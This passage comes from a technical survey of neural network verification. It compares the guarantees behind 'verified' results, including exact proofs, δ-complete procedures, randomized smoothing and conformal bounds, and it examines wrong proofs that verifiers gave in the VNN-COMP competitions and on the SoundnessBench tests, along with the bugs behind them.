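| Variant labelled "corner" | 90% | 32 hours | – | Over a month |
| Trained with deel-lip, which limits how fast outputs can change | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

With all five inputs, the best of these networks still fails on about 2.4 million boxes. Storing the corners of those boxes in the same format would take nearly 100 megabytes, which is far more than the networks take but about a fortieth of the size of the original tables.

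The share of proved boxes is a poor guide to how often the fallback would be needed in a real conflict. DeepPoly had the most difficulty where the scores for different advice are close, and the exact solvers were needed where the system orders an avoidance turn. At long range the right advice is nearly always "clear of conflict", which is easy to prove. Fixing the speeds is another weakness, because Damour and colleagues describe the chosen values as the worst case only "most of the time".

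The proofs also show only agreement with the tables, so they would not reveal a mistake in the tables themselves. Few other applications have such a reference. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because the tables supply the correct answers. No table lists the right answer for every image a camera might take, so a vision system would need a different fallback.

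### Bounding generalisation error

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, uses a similar division to bound a network's generalisation error, which is its error on inputs outside the training data. Such bounds are usually statistical and hold with a stated confidence. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method that instead gives a mathematical guarantee, for networks that approximate a function of a few bounded inputs.

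The method divides the input space into regions, and a solver based on relaxations tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point in each region. Where the proof fails, the method samples or generates new data and divides the region further, using rules that keep the amount of new data small. Clavière reports that the method verified the generalisation of a network for an avionics function.

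To bound the error between data points, engineers need some knowledge of how the true function behaves there. Suppose the function changes by at most 2 per unit of input, and its value is known at the centre of a region of radius 0.05. The true value then differs from the known one by at most 0.1 anywhere in the region. If the solver proves that the network's output stays within 0.3 of the known value, the error is at most 0.4 throughout the region. Splitting the region into smaller ones of half the radius and computing the function at their centres reduces the 0.1 to 0.05, and usually tightens the solver's bounds as well.

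This works for a handful of inputs, but the number of regions and data points grows too quickly for images. The result also depends on the threshold. If the application can tolerate an error of only 0.2, a correct proof that the error stays below 0.4 does not show that the network is accurate enough.

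## The kinds of guarantee behind the word verified

Researchers use "verified" and "certified" for results with different guarantees. The guarantee may cover every input in C, 99.9% of them, or only those that a search tried. The table lists the main kinds of result, roughly from strongest to weakest. The 99.9% figures are typical settings.

| Kind of result | What a positive answer guarantees | What can still go wrong |
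|---|---|---|
| Proof by a complete method | The property holds for every input in C | Nothing within C |
| Proof by a sound relaxation | The property holds for every input in C | Nothing within C |
| "Unsat" from a δ-complete procedure | The property holds for every input in C | Nothing within C |
| Proved range for a probability | The probability of a good output lies within the range, for a stated input distribution | Some inputs fail |
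| Randomized smoothing | With 99.9% confidence, a smoothed version of the network gives one class for every perturbation below some size | The certificate is one of the 0.1% that may be wrong |
| Conformal or sampling-based bound | With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from a stated distribution are good | Some inputs fail, or the sample was misleading |
| Survival of attacks | One search, with its particular settings, found no counterexample | Any input the search did not try |

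All of this assumes that the tool has no bugs and that rounding errors do not matter.

### Proofs from complete and incomplete tools

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call complete methods "exact" and sound but incomplete ones "conservative". A conservative method can fail to certify a network even when the property holds, but when it does certify one, it proves the same statement as an exact method, that h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

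The three-unit example network f has a maximum of 1. A verifier can reach the same conclusion, that f is below 1.5, by checking every pattern of active units, by computing triangle bounds on two halves of the range, or by computing interval bounds on six pieces. A branch-and-bound proof is a collection of relaxation proofs, one for each part. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, a proof from SuperSimple, which never splits a task, earned as many points as a proof from a complete tool.

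If a tool is sometimes wrong, its completeness can indirectly affect what fraction of its proofs are wrong. Suppose two tools each run on 500 true and 500 false properties, and a bug makes each tool wrongly prove one false property. If one tool also proves 450 of the true properties, 1 in 451 of its proofs is wrong. If the other proves only 50, 1 in 51 is wrong.

### δ-complete procedures

Some problems have no exact decision procedure. For example, no algorithm can always decide whether constraints containing the sine function have a solution in the real numbers. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) showed that allowing a small, explicit error makes such problems decidable when the variables are bounded. The user chooses a positive number δ, and the procedure returns either "unsat" or "δ-sat". "Unsat" means that the constraints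 have no solution. "δ-sat" means that they have a solution after every equation p(x) = 0 is loosened to |p(x)| ≤ δ.

In verification, the constraints describe a counterexample, an input in C with h(x) ≤ 0. Loosening this condition gives h(x) ≤ δ. So "unsat" proves the property, while "δ-sat" means that some input either violates the property or comes within δ of doing so. For f and δ = 0.05, the permitted answers are:

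| Property | Smallest value of h | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|
| f is below 1.5 | 0.5 | Unsat only |
| f is below 1.01 | 0.01 | Unsat or δ-sat |
| f is below 0.9 | −0.1 | δ-sat only |

For "f is below 1.01", both answers are true statements, so the procedure may return either one. This freedom makes the problem decidable. Gao and colleagues' proof covers the region with a grid so fine that no function in the constraints changes by δ/4 or more between any point and the nearest grid point. The procedure then computes every function at every grid point to within δ/8. With a single equation, there are two cases:

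- If some computed value is smaller than δ/2 in size, the true value there is below 5δ/8, so the loosened equation has a solution and the answer is "δ-sat".
- Otherwise, the true value is at least 3δ/8 in size at every grid point and therefore more than δ/8 everywhere, so the original equation has no solution and the answer is "unsat".

The result covers sigmoid and tanh networks, for which nobody knows an exact procedure that always works.

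The grid has too many points to check in practice, so solvers use a form of branch and bound. They discard boxes in which interval arithmetic rules out a solution and split the others. If a solver cannot discard a box smaller than a preset size, it stops and answers "δ-sat". An ordinary verifier would have to leave this box undecided. But the functions barely change across such a small box, so if the interval bounds are tight enough at that size, every point in it comes within δ of satisfying the constraints.

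Repeated halving with interval bounds never proves "f is at most 1", but a δ-complete procedure stops once the box next to zero is narrow enough. It correctly returns "δ-sat", because f comes within δ of exceeding 1 there.

"δ-sat" is therefore more informative than "unknown". A verifier that computes one triangle bound returns "unknown" for "f is below 1.5", although the margin is 0.5. A δ-complete procedure with δ = 0.05 must prove this property. Gao and colleagues argue that a system is hardly safe in practice if a tiny numerical change would make it unsafe, so "δ-sat" is a useful warning. The warning is useful only if δ is small compared with the margins that matter. If a classifier's correct class leads by only 0.04 throughout C, a procedure with δ = 0.05 may return "δ-sat" even though the classifier is correct everywhere in C.

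### Randomized smoothing and its abstentions

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing network and gives guarantees about the new one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image and returns the class that the original network, or base classifier, is most likely to choose for the noisy image.

Suppose the base classifier chooses class A with probability at least p under this noise, where p is above ½. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier then returns A for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

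R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. The proof considers the base classifier for which shifting the image by a distance r does the most damage. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even in this case, the probability of A falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above ½ as long as r is below R.

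The theorem assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, at radius 0.5. At that time, no other certified method had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier on its own.

The probability p is impossible to compute exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it. It first runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess A. It then uses 100,000 new copies to compute a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001. The procedure returns the class and a radius if the bound is above ½, and abstains otherwise.

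The procedure relies on random samples, and the chance that they lead it to return an invalid radius is at most 0.1%. A valid radius covers every shorter perturbation, so searching for the worst one doesn't help an attacker unless the radius is invalid.

Abstaining is this method's version of "unknown". It can mean no class has a majority under noise, or the majority is too small to confirm with the samples taken. Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. This limit applies even to a base classifier that returns A for every image, where the true radius is infinite. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples.

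The smoothed classifier also has to sample each time it classifies an image, and it abstains if no class is clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make abstentions much more common while staying within the certified radius. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.989, R is about 1.14, and a perturbation of length 1 can reduce the probability of A to 61%. With 100 samples, α = 0.001 and only two competing classes, the prediction procedure needs at least 67 votes to return A, so it would abstain about 85% of the time. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's true class stays the same, but the system still needs a safe way to handle abstentions.

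### The arithmetic of many certificates

A failure probability of 0.001 applies to each certificate separately. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with α = 0.001, so the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If each certificate had exactly a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 10,000 were right would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

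Ten errors change a reported accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. They matter more if an engineer needs every certificate to be correct, for instance because each one covers a different operating condition. The engineer can then limit the chance of any error by dividing the allowed failure probability by the number of certificates. With α = 10⁻⁷ for each certificate, the chance of even one error among 10,000 is at most 0.1%.

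With 100,000 samples, this stricter setting lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

### Conformal and sampling-based bounds

Conformal methods run a network on random inputs and use the results to predict how it will behave on new ones. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies them to networks that label every pixel of an image. In the simplest version, the tool draws m inputs from a chosen distribution over C, computes a score for each output, sorts the scores and uses one near the top as a limit on future scores.

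Setting the limit at the second-highest of 8,000 sampled scores guarantees, with 99.7% confidence, that at least 99.9% of new inputs score no higher. If more than 0.1% of inputs exceeded the limit, one would expect more than eight of the samples to exceed it. Only one does, and the chance of seeing so few in that case would be about 0.3%.

To get tighter bounds, Hashemi and colleagues first collect outputs from a separate set of random inputs and take the smallest convex region that contains them. They add a final step to the network that moves any output outside this region to the nearest point in it. They then use conformal inference to bound how far the network's original outputs lie from the adjusted ones, and enlarge the region by that amount. The resulting set covers all the pixels at once, whereas separate certificates for the 262,144 pixels of a 512 × 512 lung image, each with a failure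 probability of 0.001, would allow 262 wrong ones in expectation. Their method took 5.6 minutes on average to analyse a lung-segmentation network with 14.8 million parameters.

NNV entered VNN-COMP 2025 with a conformal method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, competing against tools that offer proofs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the method scales better to large networks and inputs than NNV's other methods. A "proved" verdict based on it could earn the same points as a proof. NNV's published total of 747 "proved" verdicts does not separate proofs from probabilistic results. NNV used the method again in the 2026 competition, as did n2v, its Python successor.

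*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to three properties of a small object detector, with 9,230 samples for each. The stated guarantee is that, with at least 99.9% confidence over the choice of samples, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the computed set. NNV returned "unsat" for all three properties because the set did not touch the unsafe region. But the set may leave out the outputs of some inputs, so counterexamples may still exist.

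This can easily happen with the network f. The property "f is below 0.9999" is false because f(0) is 1, but it fails on only 0.005% of the range from −2 to 2. If a tool draws 9,230 inputs uniformly at random from this range and uses the second-highest output as its upper limit, there is about a 92% chance that the limit is below 0.9999 and the tool reports that the property holds. Its guarantee would still be correct, because the property holds for more than 99.9% of inputs.

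A smoothing certificate, if correct, covers every perturbation below its radius, but a conformal guarantee allows exceptions even when it is correct, and an attacker can look for them. The 99.9% also no longer applies if real inputs follow a different distribution from the one sampled.

Other sampling methods give guarantees of the same form. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) shows that a conformal prediction problem can generally be rewritten as a scenario optimisation problem, which replaces a condition on all inputs with conditions on a random sample. Both approaches have one parameter for the share of violations and another for the confidence. By contrast, Li and colleagues compute probability ranges that are proved for the assumed input distribution, so they carry no additional risk from an unlucky sample.

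### Surviving an attack

When a falsifier finds nothing, we can be certain only that its search failed. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed robust. An "unsat" answer from SobolBox also means only that a search failed, since it rests on sampling and optimisation and comes with no stated probability of being right.

A good attack can still be better than random sampling at finding rare counterexamples. For "f is below 0.9999", a gradient-based search that starts anywhere between −1 and 1 climbs towards x = 0 and finds a violation if its steps are small enough. Half of the random starting points lie in this interval, so ten starting points have a 99.9% chance of including at least one in it. Without a gradient search, 9,230 random samples would miss every violation 63% of the time. The attack is therefore much more likely to find a violation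 of this property, although the conformal result comes with a stated guarantee.

### Strength of proof and scope of claim

Even the strongest proof can cover only a small part of the input space. For example, local robustness proofs for 10,000 test images cover only a small neighbourhood around each image, and a new photograph will usually lie outside all of them.

Some neighbourhoods are tiny. In MetaRoom, a competition benchmark for indoor robots, the specifications let the camera move by distances such as 0.01 millimetres or turn by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. In SafeNLP, each input region is the smallest box around the numerical representations of a sentence and its automatically generated variants. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new paraphrase of the sentence may fall outside it.

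Robustness cannot simply be extended to all inputs, because every useful classifier must change its answer somewhere between an image of a cat and an image of a dog. Global claims therefore use other properties. For example, the networks in the cersyve benchmark are meant to certify that a controller keeps a system safe. Their specifications cover the entire bounded state space, which has two to six variables, and require, among other things, that a system inside the certified safe set stays there.

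Other properties compare the network's outputs for two inputs. A monotonicity property, for example, may require that a larger input never gives a smaller output. The first version of the VNN-LIB format could not express properties that apply the same network more than once, but version 2.0, which the 2026 competition introduced, can.

Weaker evidence may cover a much wider range of situations. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes a statistical verifier for vision-based aircraft landing. It samples the aircraft's operating conditions, such as location and weather, and estimates how often the system fails. The paper's illustrative requirement is that the network misses the runway in at most one of 10,000 approaches, which a robustness proof for one runway image cannot show.

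Plain sampling can bound the probability of failure, but it would take about 69,000 independent approaches without a failure to show with 99.9% confidence that the probability is below 1 in 10,000. Showing that it is below the one-in-a-billion limit that Durand and colleagues list for catastrophic failures would take 6.9 billion. Their verifier uses fewer simulations by choosing informative cases and fitting a simpler model to the results, so its estimate also depends on how well that model and the simulator match reality.

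A correct proof that a network satisfies a property does not show that the property is the right one. In the competition's YOLO benchmark, a network that finds objects in images satisfies the specification if at least one of its predicted boxes still identifies the original object with enough confidence. The network could also report an object that isn't there and still satisfy the specification.

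## Wrong verdicts found in competitions and soundness tests

A sound method never proves a false property, but its implementation can have bugs. Several verifiers have answered "proved" for false properties. Most known cases come from VNN-COMP, where many tools run on the same instances, and from SoundnessBench, a collection of networks in which Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples.

### Checking tools against each other

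Tools in the 2021 competition did not have to supply a counterexample when they answered "violated", so the organisers had no direct evidence of which tool was right when two disagreed. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), by Stanley Bak, Changliu Liu and Taylor Johnson, describes two ways of judging answers without that evidence. Under voting, the majority answer counted as correct. Under odd-one-out, an answer counted as wrong only if one tool gave it and all the others disagreed. If only two tools had finished and their answers differed, the organisers ignored the instance.

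Both rules can penalise the tool that is right. If three tools wrongly answer "proved" and a fourth finds a real counterexample, the fourth is outvoted. The organisers acknowledged this weakness. They gave the tools oval and ERAN joint third place, partly because their order depended on how one judged incorrect results.

Since 2022, tools have had to submit counterexamples in a standard format, which settles most disagreements, but only if the counterexample arrives in time. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes an instance that α,β-CROWN correctly reported as violated, although its team supplied the counterexample only after the competition. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN but not CGD, which had wrongly answered "proved". In 2024, according to Brix and colleagues, NeuralSAT and CORA received penalties for the format of their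 output, not for wrong verdicts. A tool's penalties are therefore only a rough guide to how many false properties it has reported as proved.

### The vision-transformer benchmark of 2023

A wrong proof can also escape notice when nobody finds a counterexample. In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of vision transformers. Marabou answered "proved" for every instance, and no participant found a counterexample, so the competition's own results could not have revealed an error. Zhou and colleagues report that Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in the way it used an external solver.

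The team had removed images on which an attack could succeed, which made the benchmark harder for verifiers but nearly useless for catching wrong proofs. The team now warns about this in its description of the benchmark.

Many of Marabou's verdicts may still have been true, since α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the benchmark's 200 instances in 2025. But a faulty calculation is not evidence for its conclusion, even when the conclusion is true, and the same fault could produce a false verdict on another network.

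This gap remained in later competitions. In 2025, no tool found a counterexample on the vision-transformer benchmark, YOLO or NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming. The tools gave 999 "proved" verdicts on these three benchmarks, and the competition had no way to show that any were wrong. On YOLO, NNV came first with 71 "proved" verdicts, ten more than α,β-CROWN. NNV can use a statistical method that allows exceptions, and the results don't show whether any of its extra verdicts were false.

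### The two scorings of 2025

The table breaks down the penalties that Kaulen and colleagues counted in the 2025 regular track, with an exact check of counterexamples and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Arrows show how the tolerance changed the number of penalties on a benchmark.

| Tool | Exact check | With tolerance | Where the penalties arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | SafeNLP 21 → 403, SAT ReLU 33, ACAS Xu 1 |
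| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench 0 → 18, cersyve 1, SafeNLP 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 0 → 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench 0 → 12, CIFAR-100 4, TinyImageNet 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom 0 → 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |

The total rises from 62 to 495, but neither figure is a count of wrong proofs. The exact check is too lenient in some cases. All 50 instances of the competition's SoundnessBench have counterexamples, so the 30 "proved" verdicts that CORA and NeuralSAT gave there were wrong, yet each of these verdicts earned ten points under the exact check. α,β-CROWN also earned full points for counterexamples on all 50 instances, so opposite answers to the same instance both earned points.

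The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 200 image-classification instances. NNV returned "proved" 190 times and never "violated", while α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. NNV won this benchmark under the exact check but came last, with a score of zero, under the tolerance. The number of wrong verdicts may be higher than 19, because the benchmark's proposers say that around 18% of the instances have known counterexamples. If that holds for these 200, at least 26 of NNV's 190 verdicts were wrong.

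The tolerance can also be too strict, penalizing a correct proof because an input comes close to violating the property. This may have happened to PyRAT on MetaRoom, where the input regions are tiny. PyRAT gave 97 proofs and 3 counterexamples, whereas α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each found 5 counterexamples. PyRAT's two penalties appear only when the tolerance is applied, and its developers designed PyRAT to account for rounding in its own calculations. The published totals are not enough to tell whether PyRAT or the other tools were right.

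Kaulen and colleagues' count also includes penalties for "violated" verdicts without a valid counterexample, which don't involve proofs. NeuralSAT's five penalties under the exact check may all be of this kind. It had 25 accepted counterexamples and 4 penalties on CIFAR-100, and 37 accepted counterexamples and 1 penalty on TinyImageNet. The sums, 29 and 38, equal the numbers of counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, as one would expect if NeuralSAT recognised the same violations but failed to supply a valid input for five of them.

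Changes in the rules also make it hard to compare years. NeuralSAT received no penalties on SafeNLP in 2025 but 86 in 2026, although the organisers list the same version of its code for both years. nnenum's penalties on the same benchmark rose from 0 to 54. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to lie exactly inside the allowed region, so some of these penalties may be for inputs that earlier rules would have accepted. α,β-CROWN's single penalty on SoundnessBench in 2026 is harder to dismiss because the benchmark is designed to expose wrong proofs, but an invalid counterexample could also have caused it.

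### SobolBox's errors

SobolBox accounts for 88% of the penalties in the tolerant scoring. Most of its errors come from its design rather than from bugs, because it is a falsifier that also reports properties as proved. It runs the network on a Sobol sequence, a set of points that covers the input region more evenly than random ones. It then starts an optimiser from the points with the most extreme outputs and takes the lowest and highest values found as the network's output range. If this range contains no violation, SobolBox reports that the property holds.

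SobolBox's range can be too narrow, because it covers only the outputs between the extremes that the search has found. For example, the three-unit network f has a maximum of 1. If the highest output the search found were 0.97, SobolBox would return "proved" for the false claim "f is below 0.98". Such verdicts are not failed proofs, because the program would have worked as its developer intended.

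However, the results on SafeNLP do not support his description of these verdicts as "high-confidence". α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 instances in that benchmark and proved 433. SobolBox returned "proved" 816 times, and the tolerant scoring rejected 403 of these verdicts, or 49%. Few of the rejections can be due to the tolerance itself, because if many of the 403 properties were true, other tools would probably have proved some of them and received penalties too. Five other tools, which together gave more than 1,700 proofs on this benchmark, received no penalties in either scoring, and CORA received one.

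### SoundnessBench

To test a verifier without relying on other tools, testers need false properties whose counterexamples they know but the verifier will have trouble finding. If the verifier finds a counterexample easily, it stops before using the code that computes proofs.

Zhou and colleagues train networks to have hidden counterexamples. They start with random inputs, either lists of 10 numbers or 5 × 5 pixel images with one or three colour channels, and give each a random label. The radius ε is 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, they choose ten inputs and pick a counterexample for each by changing every number in the input by 98% to 100% of ε. Ten more inputs have no hidden counterexample, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

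Training then has two conflicting aims. One part of the loss makes the network give the wrong answer at the planted points, but only by a margin of about 0.01, because a larger margin would make them easier to find. The other part trains the network to answer correctly on inputs found by attacks. Zhou and colleagues kept the attacks from the last 300 rounds of training, because learning to resist only the latest attack undid the network's resistance to earlier ones. In their comparison on four networks, keeping only the latest attack produced no hidden counterexamples, and removing the margin limit left an average of at most 1.2 out of 10.

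After training, they attacked each network again, using projected gradient descent with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, as well as AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks. They kept only the counterexamples that these attacks failed to find, which left 206 of the 260 they had planted, spread over 26 networks with nine architectures. On one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the planted points lie on average 0.00026 from the nearest input that the network classifies correctly. A cube extending that far in each direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the input region, so random sampling has essentially no chance of hitting it.

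The tests covered four verifiers and allowed 100 seconds per instance. Two of the verifiers were run with two ways of splitting, and one was run in two versions. Zhou and colleagues published percentages, which the table converts to counts. For Marabou, the averaged percentages are consistent with more than one possible number of counterexamples found.

| Tool | Planted instances | Wrongly proved | Counterexample found | No verdict |
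|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 206 | 10 | 10 | 186 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 | 7 | 192 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 206 | 10 | 6 | 190 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 | 10 | 192 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | 0 | 186 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | 3–12 | 165–174 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | 3–21 | 165–183 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support the vision transformers, which have 20 of the planted counterexamples.

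α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT found at most 5% of the counterexamples, so comparing their answers would rarely have exposed a wrong proof. α,β-CROWN did much better in the 2025 competition, where it found all 50. Its developers had proposed that benchmark, and several of them also worked on the original SoundnessBench, so they knew how the counterexamples had been planted. They also published the bugs that the benchmark exposed in their own tool.

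### One bug in two leading tools

Among the tools that gave wrong proofs, the overall rates were between 2% and 14%, but the errors were unevenly distributed. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave correct proofs or no verdict on most architectures, and all their wrong proofs came from networks with an average-pooling layer. One of these networks has nine instances with planted counterexamples. Both tools wrongly proved all nine when splitting on units, while α,β-CROWN wrongly proved six and NeuralSAT three when splitting on inputs. Another network has only one such instance, and both tools wrongly proved it with either kind of splitting.

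An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and outputs the average of the values inside it at each position. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves between positions. Each pixel affects one average if the stride equals the kernel size, but can affect several if the stride is smaller, because the windows then overlap.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that kernel size and stride were equal. When they were not, it gave no warning and computed invalid bounds. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who corrected the code, and both verifiers adopted the correction.

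Comparing the two tools would not have revealed this bug, because they agreed on most of the wrong proofs. Under the 2021 voting rule, they would have counted as two votes for the same mistake. An engineer who wants to check one tool's result with another should therefore find out which components they share. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA, and at least six of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition can use the solver Gurobi.

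Gurobi may also have contributed to Marabou's errors. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly proved all ten planted instances on a tanh network and 19 of the 20 on vision transformers. These errors support the earlier doubts about its perfect result in the competition. Marabou's developers suspect a bug in the interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the exact cause is unknown.

### SAT ReLU

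SoundnessBench contains known false properties but no known true ones, while Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark has both. It consists of 100 random 3-SAT problems, half of which have a solution, written as networks much as in Katz and colleagues' hardness proof. Manino therefore knows the correct verdict for each instance without running a verifier.

The puzzles have between 2 and 100 variables, and one to five times as many clauses. The network's first output is at least 1 if the input satisfies every clause. The second is positive if any variable lies strictly between 0 and 1, so that fractional values don't count as a solution. Two ReLU units per variable are enough for this. For example, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

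| Tool, 2025 | Correct "proved" (of 50) | Correct "violated" (of 50) | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA (each) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 50 | 0 |
| nnenum | 9 | 35 | 0 |
| NNV | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 10 | 33 |

Because the correct answers are known, the table also shows missed proofs. PyRAT never gave a wrong answer but left 41 true properties unproved. In an ordinary benchmark, these would be indistinguishable from false properties whose counterexamples nobody had found.

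SobolBox earned no points on the 50 true properties. This is odd for a tool that answers "proved" whenever its search fails, because true properties have no counterexamples to find and it should have answered "proved" on many of them. Its 33 penalties may therefore be for invalid counterexamples rather than wrong proofs, but the published totals do not separate the two.

NeuralSAT and CORA got every SAT ReLU instance right but gave wrong proofs on SoundnessBench in the same competition. SAT ReLU networks have one fully connected hidden layer, so they cannot reveal a fault in the code for pooling, convolutions or any activation other than ReLU.

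### What a clean record shows

A tool can pass a soundness test by giving no verdicts. PyRAT gave no wrong proofs on SoundnessBench, but it also gave no verdict on any of the 186 instances with planted counterexamples that it could read. It proved 34 of the 240 instances without planted counterexamples, but none of these proofs involved average pooling or tanh, so its lack of wrong proofs is weak evidence that it is sound on those layers. The evidence is also weak for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on vision transformers, where neither tool proved any instance.

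Loose bounds can hide a bug in the same way. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT ran the same faulty code on a third average-pooling network, which had ten planted counterexamples, but gave no wrong proofs. This was probably because the bounds, though invalid, were still too loose to prove anything about this network.

Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by adding their own bugs to both tools. The first bug reduced the radius of the input region and narrowed the bounds inside the network by the same percentage. On four small convolutional networks, the benchmark exposed it only when the reduction reached between 26% and 50%. The second bug made the tools randomly discard a share of the new pieces at every step of branch and bound, and the benchmark exposed it only when that share reached between 38% and 45%.

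Zhou and colleagues present these results as evidence that the benchmark works, but the results also show that it can miss serious faults. Every planted counterexample lies at least 98% of the way to the edge of the region, so a tool that shrinks the region by 3% no longer examines that point. The tool with this fault still passed the test, most likely because its bounds were too loose to prove the property even on the smaller region. If developers later tighten the bounds, the tool could begin to give wrong proofs even if they introduce no new bug. Tests therefore need repeating after an improvement in precision.

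The choice of instances also affects whether a competition exposes wrong proofs. In 2025, developers knew that every competition instance of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, so a tool could have avoided wrong proofs on them by never answering "proved". In 2026, the benchmark's description stated only that some specifications contained hidden counterexamples.

A clean record is most useful when the tool has proved many true properties and rejected false ones on networks with the same kinds of layers as the user's. The average-pooling bug shows why an overall error rate is not enough. With splitting on units, α,β-CROWN wrongly proved about 5% of the planted instances overall but 100% of those on one network. An engineer whose network had overlapping pooling windows would have faced an error rate closer to 100%.

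### Finding and repairing the faults

A wrong verdict on a network with thousands of units does not show where the verifier's mistake is. *DelBugV* (Raya Elsaleh and Guy Katz, 2023) presents a tool that reduces such a case to a smaller one using delta debugging, a standard technique that repeatedly simplifies a failing input and keeps each change that still triggers the failure. Here the input is a network with a property, and the smaller network doesn't need to compute anything useful. Elsaleh and Katz applied the tool to four verifiers that had given wrong results in the 2021 competition, and reduced some of the failing cases by as much as 99%.

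When two verifiers disagree, DelBugV finds the faulty one much as the competition does, by running the network on the counterexample. If the counterexample is invalid, DelBugV treats the tool that supplied it as faulty and uses the other as the reference. But the other tool's verdict may still be wrong, because the property may fail at a different input. DelBugV also needs a failing case to start from, so it helps more with repairing bugs than with discovering them.

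Fuzzing looks for new failures by automatically generating many unusual test cases. *DeepGalaxy* (2022) applies it to network verifiers by altering both networks and specifications, but nobody knows the right answer for a newly generated case. Fuzzers for other tools avoid this problem by building cases whose answers are related. Yinyang, for instance, tests logic solvers by combining pairs of formulas that are either both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable, so the expected answer for the combination is known. A fuzzer could check network verifiers in a similar way by shrinking the input region. If a verifier proves that f is below 1.5 for x from −2 to 2, it must not report a violation of that bound for x from 0 to 1.

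A verifier can also test its own bounds while it runs. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that entered the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with its computed bounds. If ACT had calculated that f never exceeds 0.8, running f at x = 0 would give 1 and expose the mistake. This check can reveal a bug even when the property has no counterexample. It can still miss bounds that are only slightly too narrow, because the samples may never reach the extreme values.

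Some researchers have begun to prove parts of a verifier correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) covers the part of the VeRAPAk verifier that divides an input region into smaller ones. A mistake in this component could lose a piece of the region, as in Zhou and colleagues' second artificial bug. The paper uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the division is geometrically correct and always finishes. The proof applies to a model of the component, while the verifier runs Python code. Fuzz tests check the Python code against the conditions in the model, but a difference they miss could still lead to a wrong verdict.

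## Rounding errors and the gap between the verified and the deployed network

Even a verifier without bugs can prove a property that the deployed network violates. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, while a computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after almost every operation. The proof then applies to a function slightly different from the one the computer evaluates.

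### Rounding and the order of additions

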